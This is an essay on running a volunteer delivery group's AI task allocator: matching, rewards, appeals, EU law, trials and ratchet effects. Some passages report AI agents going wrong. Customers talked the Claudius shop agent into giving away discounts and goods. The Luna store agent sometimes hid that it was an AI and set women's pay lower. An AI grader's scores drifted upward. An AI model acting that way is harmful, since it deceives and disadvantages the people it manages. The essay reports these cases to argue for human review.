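If the experienced member takes the hard trip and the newcomer takes the easy one, they complete 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 trips on average. If they swap, they complete 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Random assignment produces each arrangement half the time, so the average is 1.4. Over 100 trips, half of them hard, members complete 80 with good matching and 70 with random assignment. They also complete 70 if everyone gets an equal share of hard and easy trips, which was roughly the mistake in the Peruvian algorithm.

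The experienced member is better at both trips, so the allocator has to compare the size of the advantage on each rather than just pick the best person for each trip. Experience adds 0.5 to the chance of completing the hard trip but only 0.1 to the chance of completing the easy one, so the group should send the experienced member on the hard trip.

Good matching also makes skill harder to see. Under the best arrangement, both members complete 80% of their trips, so an allocator that compares raw completion rates will conclude that they are equally good and may start assigning trips at random. It needs to compare members on trips of similar difficulty. The allocator will also have little evidence of when newcomers are ready for hard trips, because they rarely get them under this arrangement. Sending a newcomer on a hard trip with an experienced member would provide some evidence and do less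 harm than letting the newcomer fail alone.

Members may not accept the best arrangement if both trips pay the same. If each completed trip pays $2, the experienced member can expect to earn $1.80 from the easy trip and $1.60 from the hard one, which is also more tiring. Anyone paid this way has a reason to refuse hard trips. If experienced members also answer offers fastest, they will take the easy trips and leave the hard ones to newcomers, which is the worst arrangement.

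Suppose the hard trip costs either member an extra $1 worth of effort, and let *h* be its reward. The experienced member prefers it when

0.8*h* − $1 > $1.80, or *h* > $3.50

The newcomer still prefers the easy trip as long as

0.3*h* − $1 < $1.60, or *h* < $8.67

Any reward between $3.50 and $8.67 therefore leads both members to choose the trip that suits the group. Above that range, the newcomer also wants the hard trip, and the group pays more for worse results. The group should set the higher rate in advance, based on features of the trip such as stairs or distance, so that members can't push it up by refusing trips.

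If the group doesn't pay, it can still give more credit for a hard trip or count it as two trips when sharing out the month's work. It should also tell members what they are agreeing to. Researchers at 412 Food Rescue built a model to predict how difficult a trip would be. Fang reports that volunteers in a user study found the predictions helpful for making decisions but strongly wanted more explanation of them.

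### Sharing out thankless tasks

Some jobs, such as washing crates or writing up the minutes, need no special skill, but nobody wants them. *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) studied tasks that everyone would prefer somebody else to do. It found that women volunteered for them more often than men, were asked to do them more often and were more likely to agree. The research included laboratory experiments with students and data on a real request for committee members. That request went by email to 3,271 university staff, according to Harvard Kennedy School's account of the same title.

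People's expectations of women seem to explain this better than women's own preferences do. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Women accept more requests for tasks with low promotability. Why?*, people believed that women were more likely to volunteer. That belief made women more likely to volunteer and men less likely. For example, a man who expects a woman to take the minutes can wait for her to offer. The belief also led both men and women to ask women to take on such tasks.

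A trained allocator could make this worse even without data on gender. If it sends requests to whoever is most likely to accept, members who have said yes before will get more requests, and their acceptances will look like evidence that they don't mind. In an invented example, the delivery group has 100 members and has to wash its crates 20 times a month. If only ten members ever agree, each does it twice a month, whereas each would do it once every five months if everyone took turns.

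Rotation works here because nobody has to volunteer or guess who will agree. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* also recommends assigning low-status tasks instead of waiting for volunteers, and giving people some recognition for doing them. Rotation can't make the job pleasant, and for tasks that need skill it is no better than random assignment, so the group should rotate crate washing but match the hard trips to members' skills. Members will sometimes need to swap turns, and the allocator should record the swaps, because otherwise the same ten people may end up washing crates again as a favour to their friends.

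### How much enjoyment should count

Members can also differ in which trips they like. Someone may be excellent at early runs to the wholesaler and hate them. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, examined how people and language models handle such conflicts. They asked 800 Americans, recruited online, and 21 language models to act as a manager giving projects to either a human worker or an AI. Each choice came with the difference in accuracy between the human and the AI, and a score from −100 to 100 for how much more or less the human would enjoy the project than their usual work.

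People were willing to give up some accuracy to make the work more enjoyable. On average, about 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy, so 35 points could make up for the human's accuracy being 10 points lower. People gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to giving them a pleasant one. For 600 of the participants, each project also carried a label of low, medium or high stakes. The enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy was 3.0 points at low stakes, 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high.

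Most of the language models also considered enjoyment, but their choices depended much more on the stakes than people's did. Between low and high stakes, the number of enjoyment points needed to choose the less accurate worker rose by 3.2 for people and by 18.1 for the median model. Of the 21 models, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, but 19 gave it less at high stakes, where five never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment. If a delivery group labels every trip "urgent", its allocator might therefore ignore what members like. The models also differed widely, so switching models could change who gets which trips even if the instructions stay the same.

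These were hypothetical choices between a person and an AI, and each concerned a different worker. Collins and colleagues note that managers might give enjoyment more weight if they risked losing the worker. For volunteers, that risk may matter more than accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that sending a member on a trip they dislike makes the trip 5 percentage points more likely to be completed but adds a 1% chance that the member quits. If the member makes 7 trips a month, the group gains an average of 0.05 trips that day but loses an average of 0.07 in the next month alone. The group should ask members which trips they want to avoid and tell the allocator how much weight to give their answers, instead of letting the model decide.

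### What to leave to a coordinator

Software can help a coordinator without making any assignments. Shi and colleagues trained a model for 412 Food Rescue to predict which trips volunteers would claim without the dispatcher's help. They most wanted to avoid predicting a claim for a trip nobody would take, because the dispatcher might ignore it and the food could go to waste. In tests reported by Fang, the model was almost always right when it predicted that volunteers would claim a trip, but it identified only 64% of the trips they did claim. If 16 of 100 trips would go unclaimed without the dispatcher's help, such a model would predict claims for about 54 and leave the dispatcher 46 to watch, including virtually all of the 16.

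The organisation has also tried using a language model on volunteers' comments. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps organisers sort these comments and decide what to act on. A driver's comment may contain soft information, such as a warning about a rude shopkeeper.

In the delivery group, the allocator could list ordinary trips, limit notifications and run the rota for crates. It could also propose a member and a time for each hard trip, and let the coordinator change either. If 35 of the 700 monthly trips are hard and each takes six minutes to consider, the coordinator would spend three and a half hours a month on them.

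The coordinator should choose a newcomer's first few trips and decide who accompanies them. The coordinator should also handle private matters, such as a bereavement, a bad back, or two volunteers who should not share a shift. Members may be willing to tell someone they know about these but not want them in a database. When a trip is still unclaimed an hour before the food has to go out, a call from the coordinator is harder to ignore than another notification. But the coordinator will be tempted to phone whoever always says yes, so the allocator should show how often each member has already helped at the last minute.

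## Letting people appeal and overrule the agent

A coordinator who knows the members can improve an assignment before the driver leaves. Once the allocator has scored the trip or withheld a reward, a mistake lasts until someone who can correct it notices. The Conversation describes a man named Diallo who lost his job because a former manager hadn't renewed his contract on a new computer system, and other automated systems then acted on the missing renewal. His managers could not explain or overrule the dismissal. No AI was involved, but an allocator connected to a group's payments and accounts could leave a coordinator equally unable to explain or overrule its decisions.

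### What an appeal does to incentives

An appeal is a member's request that a person review a decision. Suppose the allocator gives a delivery no credit because it arrived two hours late, and the driver explains that the lift was broken and the recipient lives on the eighth floor. If the coordinator restores the $2, the appeal has corrected an error by adding soft information that the log lacked. If other drivers lost credit at the same address, the appeal has also shown the designer that the score penalizes drivers for delays they didn't cause. Members who expect a fair hearing also have less reason to refuse difficult addresses, because they are less likely to lose the reward through bad luck.

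But people differ in how willing they are to complain. Let *r* be the reward at stake, *q* the chance that an appeal succeeds, and *a* the time and discomfort it costs. Someone who cares only about the money will appeal when

*qr* > *a*

Suppose a community has 50 confident members, who appeal whenever they expect to gain more than 20 cents, and 50 shy members, who appeal only when they expect to gain more than $3. The allocator wrongly refuses $2 to 20 people in each group, so each group is $40 short. The 20 confident members all appeal and win. The 20 shy members would certainly win too, but they don't appeal for only $2. All 50 confident members also make one weak claim each, with a 15% chance of winning $2, which brings their group another $15 on average.

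The appeals have reduced the total error from $80 to $55. But before the appeals each half was $40 short, and now the confident half has $15 more than it earned while the shy half is still $40 short. The group can limit this gap by making appeals easy and by correcting every similar case when one appeal succeeds. A driver who never complains would then also get the $2 for the building with the broken lift.

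Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, analysed the time employees spend trying to sway their bosses. They argued that an organisation can sometimes do better by limiting its discretion, especially over decisions that matter much more to the employees than to the organisation. One such decision is who gets the easiest trip on Saturday. The delivery group could settle it by rotation, without hearing arguments, and reserve appeals for withheld rewards, false accusations and exclusion.

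Having a language model hear the appeals could benefit persistent people even more. Anthropic reports that customers of an experimental shop persuaded its AI manager, Claudius, to issue many discount codes, and that Claudius gave some goods away. Claudius did not reliably learn from these mistakes. A later version of the experiment earned more money, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive. An AI can collect the evidence for an appeal, but a person should decide it, and a second message with no new evidence should not reopen the case.

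### Fair hearings and managers' favourites

Employees often accept an unwelcome decision more readily when the procedure is fair. In *Due Process in Performance Appraisal*, Taylor and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned pairs of employees and managers at an American state agency to the existing appraisal system or to a new one that told employees the standards in advance, let them give their side and based judgements on evidence. Employees under the new system received lower ratings than the others, yet they considered the system fairer and the ratings more accurate, and they were more inclined to stay.

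Explanations can affect behaviour as well as opinions. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) studied a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Theft rose at both, but much less at the plant where managers explained the cut fully and with evident regret. Each kind of explanation was used at only one plant, so other differences between the plants may have contributed to the gap.

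A hearing can also make people feel better without changing anything. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, and others only afterwards, when their comments could have no effect. Students considered the procedure fairest when they spoke beforehand, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who said nothing did. Members' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that appeals work, especially since workers may protest less about low pay from an AI manager. The group should look at how many decisions appeals have changed.

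Whoever hears appeals also needs some discretion. Gibbs and colleagues (2004), in *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*, studied department managers at car dealerships. The managers' bosses were more likely to add a discretionary bonus when the target in the bonus formula was hard to reach and missing it had serious consequences. These bonuses seemed to do more good when the manager had worked there longer, which Gibbs and colleagues took as a sign of trust.

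Discretion also allows favouritism. In *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) found that managers on a British fruit farm who earned a fixed wage favoured workers with whom they had social ties, such as a shared nationality, regardless of ability. Once the managers' own pay depended on how much their workers picked, they favoured the most able workers instead. Performance pay isn't an easy fix for the delivery group, because a coordinator with a bonus for logged trips would have a reason to overlook fake ones. Having a second person hear appeals against the coordinator's decisions would be safer.

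Letting people overrule software can also make decisions worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that used a test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the recommendations more often hired people who left sooner. In Peru, by contrast, managers assigned complex legal cases better than an algorithm did. The Peruvian managers already knew their analysts, while the hiring managers were judging strangers. This suggests that people should overrule an allocator when they have relevant information that it lacks, and should have to write that information down.

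### Luna and the late employee

The best-documented dismissal on an AI agent's recommendation happened in 2026 at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Andon Labs, an AI research company, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, had to open a shop and make a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked.

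Luna had trouble with routine management from the start. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. According to SUCCESS, it watched security-camera footage, saw an employee checking a phone during a quiet hour, and updated the staff handbook. It set women's pay $2 an hour lower than the pay of the man it had hired. There were too few employees for the gap to establish a general bias, but somebody should have checked it before the first payday.

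The handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded only six of these and let the other 11 pass, according to TechFeed. The shop opened 68 minutes late on one shift when the employee was working alone. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the employee bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission to do so.

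Luna did not act on its own rule because the handbook had dropped out of its memory. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which quotes the company's August 14 post. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning and then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had suggested that a person hold the conversation.

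The company said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act. The review was not fully independent, because the people who approved the dismissal worked for the company that had raised the question of whether the employee was a good fit. An agent that follows instructions could easily have taken that question as a hint to fire the employee. The reports describe no separate appeal for the employee.

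Such an appeal might have been worth hearing. Seventeen late arrivals are a strong case against anyone, and Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. But Luna had tolerated the lateness for so long that the employee had reason to think it didn't matter much. Someone hearing the appeal could have asked whether the employee had received the formal warning promised in the handbook, and whether one more chance, with the rule now clear, would have been enough.

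Most of the employee's protection came from Andon Labs rather than Luna. The company employed the staff, guaranteed their pay and gave them the legal protection of ordinary employees. It also said it would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." Luna contributed months of leniency, extra training and informal warnings, though some of the leniency was due to forgetfulness.

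An agent's leniency can also change when its operator changes the model. Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. The Star named the shop's model as Claude Opus 4.8 in August 2026, but by December the shop's screen showed Claude Fable 5.2, according to a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. Staff could therefore get a stricter manager even if the handbook stayed the same.

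Staff reactions were mixed. One colleague told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a boss, and that the dismissal hadn't unsettled him. Ynet reports that employees called working under Luna "nauseating" and "disgusting". These are a few people's impressions of one small shop, so the case is better evidence of what an agent can forget than of how workers in general respond to an AI boss.

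### What European law requires

The European Union's rules did not cover the employee in San Francisco. Three EU laws are relevant to AI allocators, and they differ considerably in whom they protect.

The Platform Work Directive applies to organisations that use automated systems to organise paid work through a website or app at a customer's request. Its rules on these systems protect self-employed people as well as employees. Any decision to suspend or close a worker's account must be made by a human. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision, or for refusing payment, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

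EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, so the national law is the one to check. Spain already had a law from 2021 that covers only part of the directive. It presumes that delivery riders for platforms are employees and gives workers' representatives a right to information about algorithms that affect working conditions.

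The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, monitor and evaluate workers, or make decisions about promotion or dismissal. An allocator that ranks drivers by past reliability would probably qualify if the drivers were workers, but a rota that gives everyone a turn at washing crates would not. An organisation using a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers about it beforehand. Amendments moved the start date for these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

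The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already protects people, whether or not they are paid. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the regulation allows such decisions because of a contract or explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. People can also ask for the data an organisation holds about them, which it must normally provide within a month, and for meaningful information about how such a decision was made.

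These rules still apply if a person merely approves everything the agent decides. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to remove drivers was little more than symbolic. The same year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

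| Law | Paid workers | Unpaid volunteers | Loose online communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Covered if a platform organises their work | Outside | Mostly outside, unless someone organises paid work for customers |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for work | Covered from December 2, 2027 | Probably outside, though the wording leaves some doubt | Outside for purely personal use; otherwise depends on whether members count as workers |
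| GDPR | Covered | Covered | Usually covered if someone processes members' personal data, except for purely personal or household use |

A reward could therefore change the delivery group's legal position as well as people's motives. Households request deliveries, software chooses the drivers, and paying drivers $2 a trip might turn the help into paid work. Refunding bus fares is less likely to do that. A group in the EU should get legal advice before making the first payment. Even if the employment rules don't apply, the group will have to handle members' records lawfully, and losing a place in the group may be significant enough to trigger the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

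Outside the EU, people's protection depends on local law. The American legal commentary *From Hire to Fire* warns that dismissals by AI can lead to wrongful termination claims and stresses the need for human involvement. Unpaid volunteers often can't bring such claims, so many have only the protection their group chooses to give.

### A minimum procedure

Willison (2026), commenting on another Andon Labs experiment in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues for keeping a person in the loop when an agent's actions affect other people. Involving a person in every trip offer would take up most of the time an allocator saves. A volunteer group can let the allocator act alone when a member can easily refuse or reverse the result, and require a person's approval before any decision that could make someone lose money, reputation or membership.

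| Decision | Who acts first |
|---|---|
| Offering an ordinary trip, sending a reminder or running the crate rota | The allocator |
| Paying members different rates for the same work | The coordinator, after checking the whole list |
| Withholding a reward or calling a trip fake | The coordinator, after hearing the member |
| Suspending or expelling a member | Two organisers, after a conversation with the member |

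If a recipient may be in danger, the coordinator should be able to stop a member's trips immediately, as long as two organisers hear the member's side within two days. The allocator can draft the reasons for a decision, but a person should deliver bad news.

The coordinator shouldn't hear appeals against their own decisions. The delivery group could elect a panel of one driver, one visitor and one recipient, and each appeal would go to a panel member who isn't a close friend of anyone involved. Members would have 14 days to appeal, by message or phone, and would get a written answer within seven days. An expulsion would wait for that answer unless someone's safety was at stake. If the panel missed the deadline in a dispute over money, the group would pay. This would give the organisers a reason to be prompt, but it should apply only to members who have completed their accompanied trips. Otherwise,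 someone with 50 throwaway accounts could flood the panel with appeals and get paid when it missed the deadline.

The panel's work should be manageable. In a hypothetical month, the coordinator withholds 15 rewards and six members appeal. The appeals take half an hour each, or three hours in total. The panel also spends six minutes on each of five decisions that nobody appealed, which gives some protection to members too shy to appeal. Together, the reviews take three and a half hours, shared among three people.

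For each decision that needs a person, the group should record:

- the rule in force that day and the evidence for and against the member
- the allocator's recommendation, with the model and instructions that produced it
- who decided, and why they followed or overruled the recommendation
- the date and result of any appeal, and any similar cases the group then corrected

The rules and records should be kept in a file outside the agent's memory, and the software should give the agent the current rules every time it makes a recommendation. Luna would then have had its handbook available at the third late arrival. Members should be able to read their own records and add corrections, and the group should delete the details once it no longer needs them.

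## Testing, changing and ending the scheme

A group's records show how the allocator treated its members, but not whether the scheme helps. To judge that, the organisers need to know what members would have done without it. The most practical way to find out is to start the scheme in some teams before others and compare the two.

### A trial with a comparison group

Hoenow, Bensch and Kirk (2026), in *Introducing and Terminating Monetary Incentives in Non-Regenerating Forests*, had 518 farmers in Namibia play a game in which they chose whether to clear forest. Farmers cleared less after the researchers introduced a reward for leaving the forest alone or a fee for clearing it. But farmers in a comparison group, who never faced a reward or a fee, also cleared less as the game went on, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Someone who compared only the farmers' choices before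 and after the incentives would have attributed to the money a decline that also occurred without it.

A trial can also end too soon to show whether its effects last. In 2004, Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets. These payments at first made up 20 to 25% of their practices' income. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. After one year, recorded quality on the median measure was 6.1 percentage points higher than expected from earlier trends, but after three years it was only 0.7 points higher. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, note that nobody planned a robust evaluation of either the scheme's introduction or its withdrawal.

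Suppose the delivery group wants to try paying $2 a trip, and its 100 members work in ten neighbourhood teams of ten (all the figures for this trial are invented). The organisers spend two months recording what everyone does now. They then draw lots to choose five teams to pay for four months, while the other five carry on unpaid. If each paid member makes 7 trips a month, the payments cost $700 a month. Whole teams should start together, because paid and unpaid drivers working side by side would soon talk about the difference.

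The baseline must include work that the score leaves out. The log records the trips. Members can note the hours they spend on care, with no reward attached, and the coordinator can check by phoning some randomly chosen households. Newcomers can say who showed them the route. The organisers should ask the same questions in all ten teams throughout the trial.

A baseline also makes the comparison more precise. If monthly care hours have a standard deviation of 2 hours across members, comparing 50 paid members with 50 unpaid ones gives a margin of error of about 0.8 hours. Members who give a lot of care one month probably also do so the next. If the correlation between months is 0.8, comparing how much each member's hours changed reduces the margin to about 0.5 hours. The true margin will be wider because teammates influence one another.

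Before the first payment, the organisers should write down what would stop the trial and what would justify continuing it. They might stop if care in the paid teams falls by more than an hour per member relative to the unpaid teams, or if four more members leave the paid teams than the unpaid ones. Payments could end after four months unless total hours, including care, have risen by at least two per member. If a two-hour increase came entirely from trips, each extra hour would cost about $9. The elected appeals panel should apply these rules, since the coordinator may have promised a donor good results.

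### Signs that the scheme is failing

Each failure leaves different traces, and most have an innocent explanation that the organisers should rule out first.

| Failure | Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Long-standing volunteers leave, or accept only paid tasks | Illness, exams or a house move |
| Multitasking distortion | Care and teaching decline while trips rise | Fewer lonely recipients or newcomers that month |
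| Metric gaming | Scores bunch just above a threshold | Members stop once they have earned a capped reward |
| Throwaway accounts | New accounts surge soon after a reward starts | A successful recruitment drive |

Comparing the paid teams with the unpaid ones helps here too, because exams and cold weather affect all ten teams, while a decline in care caused by the payments should appear mainly in the five paid teams.

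Signs of neglect can take years to appear. Ho and colleagues also report on 19 measures of care that never earned the doctors a reward. After one year, scores on these measures were in line with earlier trends, but after three years the median was 1.9 points lower. All 19 measures came from a single study, so this is limited evidence of neglect. Still, a four-month trial would have missed such a slow decline, so the delivery group should keep asking about care for as long as it pays for trips.

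### When the AI's scores rise and human grades do not

Suppose that over the trial's four months, the AI's average score for members' trip reports rises from 70 to 85 out of 100. The coordinator takes 20 random reports from the first month and 20 from the fourth, shuffles them, and grades them without seeing the AI's scores, the names or the dates. The coordinator's grades average 68 for the first month and 67 for the fourth.

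The AI's scores started 2 points above the coordinator's and finished 18 points above. The initial gap matters little, since one grader may be more generous than another. The 16-point increase is more worrying because it suggests that reports have changed in ways that raise the AI's scores without describing better work.

Samples this small leave much uncertainty. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 20 grades has a standard error of 15/√20, or about 3.4. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4.7, so the 95% margin is roughly 9 points either way. Quality may have fallen by as much as 10 points or risen by as much as 8. A real rise of 15 points is very unlikely, but the organisers can't say that quality has fallen. Halving the margin would take four times as many reports, or 16 hours of grading instead of four.

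The group can get a more precise estimate from the same 40 reports by subtracting the coordinator's grade from the AI's score for each one. If the sample happens to include several difficult trips, both numbers will probably be lower, and subtracting removes much of that effect. Suppose the average gap grew by 16 points in this sample, and individual gaps have a standard deviation of 10. The margin of error on that growth is then about 6 points. The AI scored every report, so the 15-point rise in its scores has no sampling error. Subtracting 16 from 15 again gives an estimated change of −1, but with a margin of 6 points instead of 9.

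The AI's own scores could not have revealed the problem. As in the mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the score is the value of the work plus a discrepancy. A 15-point rise could mean that the value rose by 15 and the discrepancy stayed the same, or that the value fell by 1 and the discrepancy grew by 16. Asking the same model to check its grades helps little, because it will probably give high scores to the same features again, and a different model may do the same.

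A growing gap may mean that members are gaming the score, or that the AI now gives higher scores to the same work. To check for a change in the AI's scoring, the organisers should have the current AI score the first month's reports again. If these still average about 70, members' reports have changed since then. If they now average 85, the AI is scoring more highly, perhaps because its supplier updated the model, and members may have done nothing differently.

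Better record-keeping can also mislead a person who grades reports. Ho and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether British doctors gave better care or just recorded it better. The coordinator should therefore phone the households behind some of the 40 reports.

### Why rising targets make people hold back

An allocator may also set targets. If good results this month raise next month's target, members have a reason to do less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

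Suppose a member earns a bonus *b* for each trip above a personal target, and each extra trip raises the target by *λ* trips in each of the next *m* months. If the member expects to keep beating the target, an extra trip earns *b* now but loses *λb* in each of those months. It is therefore worth

*b*(1 − *λm*)

If the bonus is $2 for each trip above the target, an extra trip that raises the target by half a trip for one month is worth a net $1. If the increase lasts two months, the extra trip is worth nothing.

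An allocator that updates targets from recent data can create this problem without anyone intending it. If it sets each member's target at their average monthly trips over the last three months, an extra trip raises the target by a third of a trip for each of the next three months. Then *λm* = 1, and the higher targets cancel the bonus for the extra trip. The same happens with an average over any number of months, as long as the member stays that long and values later pay as much as pay now.

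Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, tested whether people respond to such incentives. They paid students 20 cents for each fundraising letter they put in an envelope during two ten-minute periods. Some students kept that rate throughout. Others had their rate cut to 10 cents in the second period if they completed more than 29 letters in the first. In a third version, students worked in groups of seven, and the whole group's rate fell if at least four members completed more than 29. A fourth version also let the groups talk for three minutes beforehand.

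| What determined the later rate | Average output in the first period | Workers who made 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the rate was fixed | 34.6 | 24% |
| The worker's own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| The group's output | 33.5 | 29% |
| The group's output, after a talk | 31.7 | 53% |

When their own output determined the pay rate, 36% of workers made exactly 28 or 29, compared with 2% when the rate was fixed. Even someone who could make 54 and then 63 would earn more by stopping at 29 in the first period ($18.40) than by working as hard as possible ($17.10). Holding back also reduced later productivity, probably because these workers had practised less. In groups that couldn't talk, hardly anyone held back, because each person could leave it to others. Talking allowed workers to coordinate, and volunteers who share a depot could do the same because they talk all the time.

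Workers do not always notice a ratchet. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) randomly gave some new warehouse workers a bonus scheme in which working faster led to harder targets. Among 1,294 workers, effort fell by only 0.1%, although a model of fully rational workers predicted a fall of at least 5.5%. In a second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, effort fell by 1.0%. The workers seem to have found the rules too complicated. When the researchers simplified the rules in an online version, workers reacted more strongly, and the share who mentioned the effect on later targets rose from 19% to 44%.

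This is little reassurance for a delivery group. If it publishes a formula that members understand, as it should, they will also understand how their targets rise. Hiding the ratchet behind complicated rules might keep effort up, but it would mean relying on members not to see that extra work now raises their targets later.

In a very large workforce, rising targets can make people rush instead. Chuang (2020) introduces a translated investigation of Chinese food delivery, which reports that machine learning kept shortening delivery times. A researcher quoted by Caixin Global (2020) said the shrinking time limits encouraged riders to speed and run red lights. One rider among millions has almost no influence on a shared target, so slowing down alone achieves little. Workers in Cardella and Depew's silent groups were in a similar position.

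China's platforms have recently relaxed these rules. Two of the largest, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, have stopped fining riders for late deliveries, according to *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), from the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网. Meituan tried a points system in Quanzhou from late 2024 before extending it nationwide. Riders who lose too many points must take training or stop accepting orders for a time, so lateness can still cost them income. In some pilot cities, the rate of late orders rose by about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, but the article gives no source for these figures. In parts of Suzhou, time spent at red lights no longer counts against riders, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026).

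### Fixing the rules for a stated period

The simplest remedy for the ratchet is to fix rates and targets for a stated period, such as three months, and promise not to base the next ones on any member's own output. A target could instead depend on how many households need food.

The promise should be public. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) models a manager who deals with many workers and can make binding promises only about the current period. If everyone can see the manager break a promise to one worker, the others may stop trusting the manager, which gives the manager a reason to keep promises. Advance notice also helps. 赵 (2026) reports in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* that the delivery company SF has promised to give 30 days' notice of major changes that affect workers' income.

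A trial can itself create a ratchet effect. Cardella and Depew describe an experiment at a tree-planting firm where workers planted less during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher rate later. The delivery group should therefore announce the later rate before the trial starts, so that the results affect only whether payments continue.

Fixed rules are expensive when someone finds a loophole. Suppose, with invented figures, that after one month members discover they can double their reward by splitting a delivery into two trips, which costs the group $300 a month. If the group has promised not to change the rules for six months, keeping that promise costs another $1,500. A three-month promise would reduce that to $600, but members would have to worry about new rules twice as often. Frequent changes also reduce trust, as Optimism found.

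The group can limit the damage by announcing an exception in advance. The organisers could close a loophole during the period if the appeals panel agrees that the group is paying for something no household wanted. The change would apply only to later trips. The organisers could not use this exception to cut a rate just because members had worked harder than expected, or they might soon treat every generous rule as a loophole. The group should also wait until the end of the period to switch AI models, and have both models score the same reports before the switch.

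### What happens when a reward or fine ends

Cancelling a failed scheme may not restore the old situation. The best-known evidence for this comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were at least ten minutes late were fined 10 shekels (less than $3) per child. The centres cancelled the fine after 12 weeks.

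| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled over the first few weeks of the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had previously worried about some unspecified consequence if they were late too often. On this account, parents learned from the fine that they would face nothing worse than a small charge, and they still knew this after it was cancelled. Alternatively, parents may have come to see a teacher's extra time as something they could buy, and it was now free.

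Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, again with ten centres. Lateness rose when the fine was introduced and was higher still after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had been late most often before the fine. But neither study followed parents for more than four weeks after the fine ended, and a much larger fine would presumably have made them punctual.

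Research on payments to protect forests and other natural resources is more reassuring. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 users of these resources made 44,540 decisions. On average, payments increased conservation, and people did not conserve less after the payments ended than before they began. According to Monash University's *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, the payments had the most effect on people who had conserved little to begin with.

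These 16 experiments were mostly short, and such studies often measure what happens only minutes after a payment stops. A trial in Uganda measured behavior six years after a two-year payment scheme had ended. Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, offered 753 landowners free tree seedlings. In villages that had been part of the scheme, an average of 61% of the seedlings in the packages landowners chose were environmentally friendly native trees, compared with 58% in other villages. The difference was not significant, and landowners' intrinsic motivation was also about the same.

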